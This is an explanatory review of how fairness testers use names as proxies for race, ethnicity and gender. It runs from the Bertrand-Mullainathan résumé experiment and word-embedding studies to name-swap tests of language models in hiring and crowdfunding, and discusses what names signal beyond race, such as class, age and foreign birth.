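# Names as proxies for race, ethnicity and gender in AI fairness testing

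## How names came to stand for race and gender in tests of AI

Fairness testing checks whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. For instance, a test might check whether a program that sorts job applications puts women below equally qualified men, or whether a chatbot gives Black users worse advice than White ones. Testers need to know who belongs to which group. They usually don't, but they nearly always have a name. "Lakisha Washington" suggests a Black woman to many American readers and "Greg Baker" a White man, so testers use names as proxies for race and gender. The method comes from labour economics, where two researchers put such names on invented résumés in 2001, and it reached language technology about fifteen years later.

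### Why the group is usually missing

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. Almost all of them described access to demographic data as a serious barrier. Companies that gathered their own data almost always had users' age and gender, and often used both to look for bias. Outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, few had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company said that people ask "Where's race?" at every assessment.

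Law explains part of this. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives extra protection to race as a "special" category but not to age or gender, which roughly matches the split between the data the interviewees lacked and the data they had. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data so that prejudiced lenders couldn't use it, but this also kept honest lenders from checking their own decisions for bias. France goes further and collects no racial statistics (Dong and Wang, 2026, *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*).

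Asking people for their race or gender yields incomplete data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that applicants in a field dominated by the other gender may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn, which runs a voluntary survey, knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6 percent of its US members. Those members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the rest. The LinkedIn team tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but could not determine its size.

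Meanwhile, the demand for tests has grown. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions. But most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the example of a typical bank, which has data on an applicant's savings and occupation but not on protected attributes such as ethnicity.

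### Invented people and real people

Testers use names in two ways. They give an invented person a *name cue*, which is a name chosen so that a human or a model will assume the person belongs to a particular group. They also use *name-based inference*, which means guessing a real person's race, ethnicity or gender from their name, alone or with other data.

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and a rival chatbot, Pi, asks every user for a first name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name affects the replies. They took the opening message of stored chats and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next. They also had to compare many replies per name, since the model's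 answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

Jobindex, a Danish job board, stopped recording gender for people who registered a CV after September 2021. To study gender bias in recruiting there, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) inferred the missing genders from first names, using a frequency table built from about 600,000 pairs of first names and self-reported genders. Each job seeker without a recorded gender got whichever label, male or female, was more common for their first name. The method gave no label if the name was not in the table or the user had left it blank. Investigators of discrimination infer race in a similar way, usually from names and locations. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that the US government's settlement with Meta over housing ads specifies a version of one such method,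 Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

The difference matters because the two uses can go wrong in different ways. A person's *self-identified group* is the group they say they belong to, and their *perceived group* is the group that a human or a model takes them to belong to. An invented applicant has no self-identified group, so only the reader's perception of the name matters. A real job seeker can say what their gender is, and it may differ from the one the frequency table gives for their name. Eloundou and colleagues hold that nobody can reliably infer demographic attributes from names. This would be a serious problem for the Jobindex method, but not for their own test, which measures only whether the model responds to the association between a name and a group.

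Perception can still matter for real people, however. Dong and Wang give the example of a woman called Alex, whom a stranger might take for a man from her name but for a woman on sight. In a study of discrimination in résumé screening, what the screener infers from her name matters more than her own account of her gender. In an interview, her appearance matters more than her name. Testers therefore need to decide which of these facts the test is about before they choose a method, and researchers do not always do so. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, discuss an analysis of research papers on language technology that inferred authors' gender from their names. The analysis used these inferences both to count women among the authors and to examine whether other scholars cite women less. The count requires knowing how authors identify, while citation habits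 depend more on how other scholars perceive them, which may be different.

Both methods measure a *disparity*, a difference in some outcome between groups. The US gender pay gap is one example, with women earning 85 percent of what men earned in 2024. The methods differ in what they can show about the cause of a disparity. If a tester changes only the name on an application and the outcome shifts on average, the name caused the shift. If a tester sorts real applicants by inferred gender and finds a gap, the applicants may also differ in experience, occupation or where they live, so the tester can't tell from the gap alone what caused it.

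*Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, has good construct validity for weight but not for health. Gautam and colleagues argue that the construct validity of names depends on which aspect of race or gender the tester wants to measure: identity, upbringing, expression or perception. A name can be a decent measure of how strangers perceive someone's race or gender even if it is a bad measure of how that person identifies.

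### The résumé experiment

The name cue became famous through a study of hiring. Economists already had two ways of looking for hiring discrimination, both flawed. Surveys let them compare Black and White workers with similar skills, but any gap between the two groups might come from things that employers see and surveys leave out. Audit studies sent matched pairs of people, one from a minority and one White, to apply for the same job in person. But no two people match in everything, the participants knew the study's purpose and could adjust their behavior to suit it, and the studies were expensive.

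Paper applicants avoid most of this, and researchers in Britain had used them since about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan used them in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). To choose first names, they first searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names that were far more frequent among Black babies than White ones, or the reverse. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many people did not associate them with Black people and the experiment depended on perception.

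From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 job ads in Sunday newspapers for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service work. For most ads, they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, adapted from those of real job seekers. They randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones. They then counted how many of the 4,870 résumés led an employer to call or write back about an interview.

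| Résumés | Callbacks, White-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 1.49 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 1.50 |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |

Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an advantage that Bertrand and Mullainathan equate with about eight extra years of work experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate by 27 percent for résumés with White-sounding names, but by a statistically insignificant 8 percent for those with Black-sounding names.

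The difference looks smaller when counted by ad. Employers called nobody for 83 percent of the ads. About 8.4 percent of ads favoured the White-sounding applicants and 3.5 percent favoured the Black-sounding ones, so the entire difference comes from roughly one ad in eight. A study with a few dozen résumés would very likely have missed it.

Because the names were assigned at random, it is hard to dispute that they caused the difference. It is less certain what the names stood for. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that, strictly, their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names". Some employers may have overlooked the name or not connected it with race, which would make the measured gap too small. The results also do not describe the average Black applicant, who may well have a name that suggests no race. The study's design has lasted, but its 50 percent figure applies only to two cities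 and a few kinds of job at the start of the century.

### From résumés to algorithms

The same design can test software as well as people. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, applied it to Google's advertising system after noticing that a search for her own name could bring up an ad asking whether Latanya Sweeney had been arrested. The advertiser, a seller of public records, had no arrest on file for her. Sweeney collected 63 first names, most of them from the résumé experiment and a study of Californian birth records, found real people with those names, and searched for 2,184 full names on two websites. On the site that carried more ads, a Black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest.

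Because these were real people, Sweeney could also check the names against photographs online. The first names predicted race correctly for 88 percent of the Black-identifying names and 96 percent of the White-identifying ones. Some individual names did not fit the overall pattern of ads. Dustin, which parents give mostly to White babies, drew arrest ads in 81 percent of searches on one site and in all of them on the other. A test with Dustin as its only White name would have led to a very different conclusion.

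Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) brought this use of names into language technology with *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which the journal *Science* published in 2017. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. A program calculates the points from a large amount of text, placing words that appear in similar contexts near one another. The embedding they used, GloVe, was trained on 840 billion words and word fragments of web text and gave each word 300 numbers. They wanted such a large training text partly so that even fairly uncommon names would have their own points.

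Their test borrows its logic from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one set of words with another. An embedding has no reaction time, so the researchers used closeness instead. For a name *w* and two lists of words, *A* and *B*, they computed

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where the cosine (cos) is higher the more nearly two words point in the same direction. Suppose *A* holds career words such as "salary" and "office" and *B* holds family words such as "home" and "wedding". A positive score for "John" then means that John sits closer to career than to family. To compare eight male names with eight female ones, they took the difference between the two average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of all sixteen. For two lists of equal length this number can't exceed 2. It came out at 1.81,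 with the male names on the career side. To rule out luck, they asked how many of the possible ways of dividing the sixteen names into two equal lists would give a gap as large; fewer than one in a thousand did.

For race, Caliskan and colleagues reused names from the résumé experiment, along with words for pleasant and unpleasant things. White-sounding names lay closer to the pleasant words than Black-sounding names did. They pointed out that a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is would therefore score a sentence lower if someone replaced a White-sounding name in it with a Black-sounding one. This is a name-swap test, which changes only the name and compares the outputs. Researchers now run thousands of these tests on chatbots and hiring models.

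They also took 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Casey and Jordan, and compared how "female" each name's position was with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. The correlation was 0.84. The program had inferred the proportions from ordinary text, without being given anyone's gender.

This technology is long out of date. An embedding of that kind gives "Will" a single point, whether the word is a name, a verb or a legal document, so the researchers had to discard the least name-like fifth of their candidate names. The study also measured closeness between words, not decisions about people. It showed that text carries the associations that name cues depend on and that a machine can learn them, but it did not show that any applicant had lost a job as a result.

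### What the critics ask

Critics of these methods raise two questions. The first is whether a name accurately indicates group membership. A screener may not notice the name, or may infer social class or foreign birth from it as well as race, and a real person may not belong to the group that a table assigns to their name. These are problems of construct validity, and testers can at least work on them. Bertrand and Mullainathan's street survey was an early attempt to do so.

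The groups themselves may also be the wrong unit. Gautam and colleagues note that the categories of race and gender have poor construct validity, and that different ways of defining race can lead to entirely different conclusions. Better name lists don't help with this. In one of its production tests, LinkedIn combined six racial and ethnic categories into two, putting Black, Hispanic and Native American members in the same group. Osoba and colleagues had a sensible statistical reason for this. Their test compares members of different groups at neighbouring ranks, and six groups make fifteen pairings, each of which needs enough data. But if the system had ranked Hispanic members too high and Native American members too low, the two errors could have cancelled out in the combined figure. The Jobindex table has a similar limit with gender. It contains only two labels, so researchers can't use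 it to learn what happens to nonbinary applicants.

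## What a name tells a reader about race, class and origin

A name-swap test can show that changing the name changed the outcome. To attribute that change to race, the tester must also assume that the reader takes Lakisha to be Black and doesn't infer anything else from her name that might affect the decision, such as that she is poor, young or foreign. Researchers who ran these experiments on people largely took both assumptions on trust. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 studies since 1970 that had sent out letters, applications or emails under racially suggestive names. Fewer than one in five had checked how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused the names from the résumé experiment or from one other published list.

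### Which names readers take for Black

Gaddis used New York state birth records for 1994 to 2012, which give the race and education of the mothers who chose each first name. A tester who looked only at race in these records would have no reason to prefer DaQuan to Jabari, since 91.8 percent of the boys called DaQuan and 92.1 percent of those called Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari.

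Only 18.9 percent of Black children in these New York records had a name that was more common among Black mothers than White ones, so a test built on distinctive names leaves out about four in five of them. The names that Black mothers chose most often included Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla, which White mothers also chose. Distinctive names are also less exclusive to Black families than their use in experiments suggests. Researchers have used both Jamal and Keisha to represent Black applicants, but about 80 percent of children called Jamal had Black mothers, compared with only 56 percent of those called Keisha.

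Gaddis surveyed 7,881 Americans about such names through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The survey covered 200 first names, of which Gaddis classed 80 as Black, 80 as White and 40 as Hispanic. Each respondent saw 20 names, with or without surnames, and typed in the race or ethnicity they associated with each one, or "none". The table shows how often the answers matched Gaddis's classification.

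| | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| First name alone | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| With a surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| With a surname typical of the other group | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Quarter of names with the least-educated mothers | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Quarter of names with the best-educated mothers | 59.5% | 75.7% |

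The last three rows pool all the surnames, and the Hispanic ones lower the White figures. Individual names varied even more. With a Black surname, over 95 percent of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65 percent read Bria, Sade or Lyric that way.

Respondents were more likely to read a name as Black if the mothers who gave it had less education. In Gaddis's statistical model, which holds constant the share of mothers who were Black, the odds that a respondent read a name as Black were 2.8 times higher for names in the bottom quarter for mothers' education than for names in the middle half. The odds for the top quarter were less than half those for the middle half. By contrast, respondents recognised White names more often when the mothers had more education.

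This makes it hard to satisfy both of the tester's assumptions at once. A tester who picks the most recognisable names from each list will tend to pick Black names given by less-educated mothers and White names given by better-educated ones. This makes the racial signal clearer but widens the class difference between the two sets.

Surnames only partly solve the problem, because few are distinctively Black. About 90 percent of Americans named Washington are Black, but only nine of the thousand most common American surnames have a Black majority. Gaddis describes three studies of how employers treat degrees from for-profit colleges. The studies ran at around the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached quite different results on race. One paired ordinary or White first names with Black surnames and found no racial discrimination. Employers may not have realised that these applicants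 were supposed to be Black, although the studies also differed in other ways.

### What else readers infer

Mothers' education describes the people who choose a name, but a reader may know nothing about it or may hold a stereotype that exaggerates it. To measure what readers infer, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, showed 600 full names to 4,026 US residents in three surveys. They collected over 44,170 evaluations, each with a guess at the person's race, citizenship, income and education.

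Respondents guessed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to assume that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. They more often assumed that a person was a citizen if the person had an English first name and an Asian surname than if both names were Asian. Respondents identified the intended race of names from their own group 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time for names from other groups.

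These surveys always asked about race first, which may have brought stereotypes to mind before respondents answered the questions about income and education. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, addressed this problem by adding a survey of 5,631 people that asked only about social class. The order was much the same. On average, respondents placed White names above the middle class, Black names below it, and Hispanic names slightly lower still. They rated a few Black names above middle class and a few White names below it, but the two ranges barely overlapped.

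A résumé usually states the applicant's education, but readers may still infer class from the name. In a further survey of 1,858 people, the researchers included one sentence saying that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state school, or a bachelor's degree from a private Ivy League school. Respondents still placed the person in a lower class if the name was Black. An Ivy League degree made the gap much smaller but didn't close it. The gap may be smaller with a full résumé, which contains far more than one sentence, but a tester can't assume that listing the same degree for everyone removes it.

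Names also differ in the traits they suggest besides class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Two testers could each choose five names that everyone reads as belonging to Black women and still test their systems with names that suggest quite different people.

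A name cue is a *bundled signal*, meaning that it conveys several attributes at once, such as race, class and foreign birth. Gaddis (2023), in *Signaling Class*, calls the resulting doubt about what names signal "a severe problem for bias experiments".

It is less clear how much the extra attributes affect behaviour. Crabtree and colleagues (2022) point out that the surveys asked respondents to think about class, whereas nobody asks a hiring manager to do so. The evidence conflicts. Butler and Homola (*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, 2017) defended the method with an audit study in which class signals did not affect responses. Landgrave and Weller (*Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, 2021) wrote to US state legislators and found that reply rates varied with the class a name suggested, even among names of the same race. Their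 survey of how people perceived the names covered only twelve names, all of them men's, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result.

### What models infer from the same names

A language model may not infer the same things from a name as Americans do in surveys. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked this for the 30 names in *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark for testing how models decide about job candidates, borrowers and patients when only the name changes. They gave each name, without an application, to four models from three companies, and gave all 30 names to ten human volunteers.

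| | Four models | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race recovered | 100% by every model | 100% |
| Black-coded names read as lower status | 0% to 93%, depending on the model | 56% |
| White-coded names read as lower status | 0% by every model | 0% |
| Hispanic-coded names read as foreign-born | 70% and 100%, by the two models reported | 95% |

The perfect score on race reflects this particular list more than names in general. The list pairs highly recognisable first names with some of the most distinctively Black surnames, as in Jamal Washington and DeShawn Jackson. Each volunteer also rated the whole list, which may have made the three racial groups easy to spot. The ten volunteers, whom the researchers recruited themselves, can't represent the public.

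Models differ widely in how often they infer class from a name. Alibaba's Qwen never read a Black-coded name as lower status, while another model did so almost every time. If a tester ran the same names through both and found a larger racial gap in the second, the difference might come from how the models treat race or from how much class they read into the names. A survey of people can't settle which, because people read Black-coded names as lower status more often than Qwen but less often than the other model.

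Morla and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is asked what it infers from a name, its answer may come from the same associations the benchmark is meant to detect, and that it may infer something different when the name appears on a résumé. They do not interpret any result for the Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race, because nearly everyone took those names to belong to foreign-born people.

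### Age, rarity and tokens

Names also suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. Johfre (2020) tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age. Respondents were much more likely to read older-sounding names as White than as Black. A tester who compares old-fashioned White names with newer Black ones therefore varies the applicant's apparent age as well as race. Birth records are a poor guide to perceived age too, because people often misjudge when a name's bearers were born.

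Some names are also less familiar than others. Morla and colleagues' volunteers rated Black-coded names at 3.01 on a five-point familiarity scale, against 3.95 for both White-coded and Hispanic-coded names. They found Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest name on the list to pronounce and rated Black-coded names the easiest, at 4.89 out of 5 against 4.60 for White-coded names. The researchers had expected White-coded names to be the easiest.

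A name's rarity may also matter because language models process text in *tokens*, which can be whole words or fragments. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into several that also occur in unrelated words. A model could then treat two names differently because of their spelling.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to compare several of these attributes. They gave five small models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone attending a 20th high school reunion, and asked which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the most influence of these attributes, followed by age, popularity and race. The order of the two names mattered more than any of them. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were about 2.5 to 22 times those of choosing the second. The models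 tended to prefer popular names. Three of the five also leaned towards White names, while the other two leaned very slightly the other way.

The ranking shouldn't be applied to hiring, because many of the sentences were about age, and a name from the 1980s is a sensible choice for someone who has just turned 45. The number of tokens in a name made no noticeable difference, but most of the names came from lists of the 500 most popular names for each gender and decade, so this result may not hold for names rare enough to split into many tokens.

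### From a gap between names to a claim about race

The usual argument runs from "outcomes differ by name" to "the system discriminates by race". Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Changing the name changes the outcome.
2. The system takes the people with one set of names to be Black and the people with the other set to be White.
3. The system infers nothing else from the names that affects the outcome.
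4. Treating people differently because of their perceived race is racial discrimination.

A name-swap test with enough repetitions can show that the name changes the outcome. A perception check, like the one in AgentFairBench, can support the claim about perceived race. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the objection a precise form. Let *Z* be the name on an application, and let *B* be everything the reader believes about the applicant's background apart from race. A difference in outcome isolates the effect of perceived race only if

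B(Z = Emily) = B(Z = Latoya)

which means that the reader forms the same beliefs about the background of both women. Dafoe and colleagues call this condition *information equivalence*. If it fails, the gap between Emily and Latoya need not have the size, or even the direction, of the effect of perceived race. Randomisation doesn't help: the tester hands out names at random, but the reader knows that parents don't. Someone who has learned that Latoyas tend to grow up in poorer families will use that knowledge, just as people who read that an imaginary country is a democracy become more likely to picture it in Europe.

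Researchers can state background facts so that readers don't have to guess them from a name. Dafoe and colleagues tried this by rerunning an experiment in which people decide on support for a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Some respondents also saw a rating of the applicant as a worker. The rating brought beliefs about the two women closer together on most points, including work experience and criminal convictions. Beliefs still differed by name about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child soon. If researchers keep adding detail, the applicant eventually stops being believable.

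A lottery works better where one is possible. To study subsidised childcare, for example, the researchers can describe a firm that allocates its places by lottery, so that one can infer little about the employee or the firm from the fact that the employee got a place. They could think of no equivalent for race. It is hard to imagine chance determining someone's race without also changing the rest of their background.

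The objection shows only that a reader's other beliefs could explain the gap. Critics who conclude that class explains it assume too much, since a model may associate a name with a class and then ignore that association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of them strongly associated with the country's elite. Eight models divided 100 points among outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight gave high-status outcomes more points for elite surnames than for equally unfamiliar control surnames, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status outcomes 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

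The same models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. For five of the models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common surnames was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to support a conclusion, and no model consistently favoured elite surnames. The main test gave the models explicit weights for scoring each candidate, which left less room for a surname to affect the score than an open-ended judgement would. Even so, these results mean that the 93 percent figure from AgentFairBench isn't enough by itself to show that class drives a model's decisions.

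### Whether class belongs to race

An experimenter can't change a person's race and leave everything else as it was, so some scholars doubt that race can be a cause in the technical sense. Others answer this objection by rejecting the idea of race it relies on. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race can be a cause. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceived race instead, since an experimenter can change what a decision-maker perceives. Name-swap tests rely on this approach, but it leaves open what a perception of race consists of.

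Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is a collection of elements that researchers can separate, rather than a single fixed trait. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. If class is part of race, a name that suggests both Blackness and poverty is not a contaminated measure of race. Sen and Wasow recommend studies that measure the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did, and studies that vary a single element within a racial group, as a tester could do by comparing the names DaQuan and Jabari.

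Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, largely welcomed this approach but doubted that such experiments manipulate race or its elements. In Pepinsky's view, they change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race. That fairly describes a name-swap test, which changes only a line of text.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that researchers who hold class fixed can misunderstand race. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, with or without a pointed hat, to learn how they react to the same behaviour from a witch and a non-witch. But her subjects see a witch casting a spell when the woman wears the hat and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't, so they aren't reacting to the same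 behaviour.

They think race works in a similar way. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. In another, people more often classified someone as White when the person wore high-status clothing, so impressions of class shape impressions of race as well as the reverse. Gaddis's survey fits this, since respondents were less likely to see names given by better-educated mothers as Black, although unfamiliarity with those names could also explain that result.

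A researcher who controls for class therefore faces a dilemma. If seeing someone as Black involves beliefs about class, as the name surveys suggest, the control removes part of the effect that the researcher set out to measure. If it doesn't, there is nothing to control for. Controlling for class may still be justified, for example by the view that people of the same class are owed the same treatment. But that is a moral judgement about which differences in treatment are unfair, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier denied that this kind of causal comparison suits discrimination at all. In their joint paper, the two accept that empirical tests are possible if they come with an explicit account of what race is and what fair treatment requires.

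Suppose a hiring model gives Jabari and Greg the same score and DaQuan a lower one. Someone who wants to isolate race would call this class bias. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that penalizing names that sound both poor and Black is one of the ways racial disadvantage works. The tester should first check that the model associates the name Jabari with Black people, because otherwise the equal score isn't evidence of how it treats Black applicants. Crabtree and colleagues (2022) describe the mixture of race and class in a name as a "feature, not a bug" for researchers who see class as part of how discrimination happens, but as a problem for those who want to isolate race.

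The argument that class is part of race is persuasive enough that testers shouldn't remove class by default, but it doesn't extend to everything else a name conveys. A theory of race might well include class and, for some groups, the assumption that they are foreign. It is much harder to see why it would include whether a name was fashionable in the 1980s, is hard to pronounce or splits into four tokens. If one of those explains the gap between groups, the tester has found a flaw in the name list or an oddity of the model rather than racial discrimination.

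## Name-swap tests of language models and what they find

A name-swap test needs a profile without a name, a list of names for each group, a prompt for a decision or a score, and a way to compare the answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one of the largest such tests, which covered fourteen language models and followed typical steps.

### One test from start to finish

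Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies. For each advertisement they built four applicant profiles with an education, work history, age and gender but no name. They then made two copies of each profile, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The names came from the résumé experiment and from a later field experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

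The model never saw both copies at once. Each request told it to act as a hiring manager, gave the employer, job title, place and date, and added one profile. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero, so that the model would pick its most probable answer. They then computed

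gap = % of White-named profiles given "yes" − % of Black-named profiles given "yes"

Most pairs don't affect this figure, because the model gives both copies the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of these and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 953 to 443. Kline, Rose and Walters had found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers.

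Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison for gender. The table gives both gaps, in percentage points, for five of the models. A positive gap is in favour of White names or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

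None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are not significant after correction for testing fourteen models. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), and there was no measurable gap in GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026).

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and factors other than release date also matter. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B four months apart in 2024. The smaller model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the biggest racial gap in the study, while the larger had no significant gap.

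### Earlier tests disagreed

Tests from 2023 and 2024 gave conflicting results about which groups models favour. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) reports that Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people. The effect was much smaller when only a name signalled the group, and for Black names it was not significant. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write an email telling a named applicant whether they had got the job. White applicants did better than Hispanic ones in many versions of the prompt. Men with White names had the highest acceptance rate overall and men with Hispanic names the lowest, but the ranking changed with the prompt's wording.

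Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested software that retrieves résumés using embeddings. The software favored White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons, and Black men fared worst, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's (2026) summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues argued that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, so they examined whether a user's name makes the replies worse or more stereotyped.

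*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier tests of how models allocate jobs, pay and other benefits. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two found a mixture. Researchers who tested GPT-3.5 alone also reached opposite conclusions, so differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement.

One reason name-swap tests disagree is that they ask different questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and early 2024 on the same 120 résumés under men's and women's names, or under neutral names with pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14 percent more likely to be hired, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. But most of the models offered women lower salaries, though the average difference across all industries was small, at under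 3 cents on the dollar. A test of hiring alone would have found a bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

### Rating, ranking and position

Lukk tested whether the form of the question explains such reversals. Lukk studied 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns, then wrote 75 short appeals by hand, asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. Each appeal appeared under White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names of both genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among several appeals.

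When the models rated one appeal at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places behind White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, though the Hispanic gap may be chance. Black and White claimants ranked equally. The same models appear to favour Asian claimants in one format and penalize them in the other, but both effects are tiny, with the ranking penalty equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings.

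The models divided the money more evenly when the comparison was obvious. When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in only about a third of cases where race varied. Lukk then gave each claimant a different story, rotating the names so that no group always had the most moving one. The typical model now split the money equally in only 2 percent of the racial comparisons, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. The story itself still had a much larger effect. Claimants whose trouble came from outside, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those who had caused their own, for instance by quitting a job.

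Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, and such an average is above zero even if names have no effect. The average grows when answers vary more for other reasons, as they do when every claimant tells a different story.

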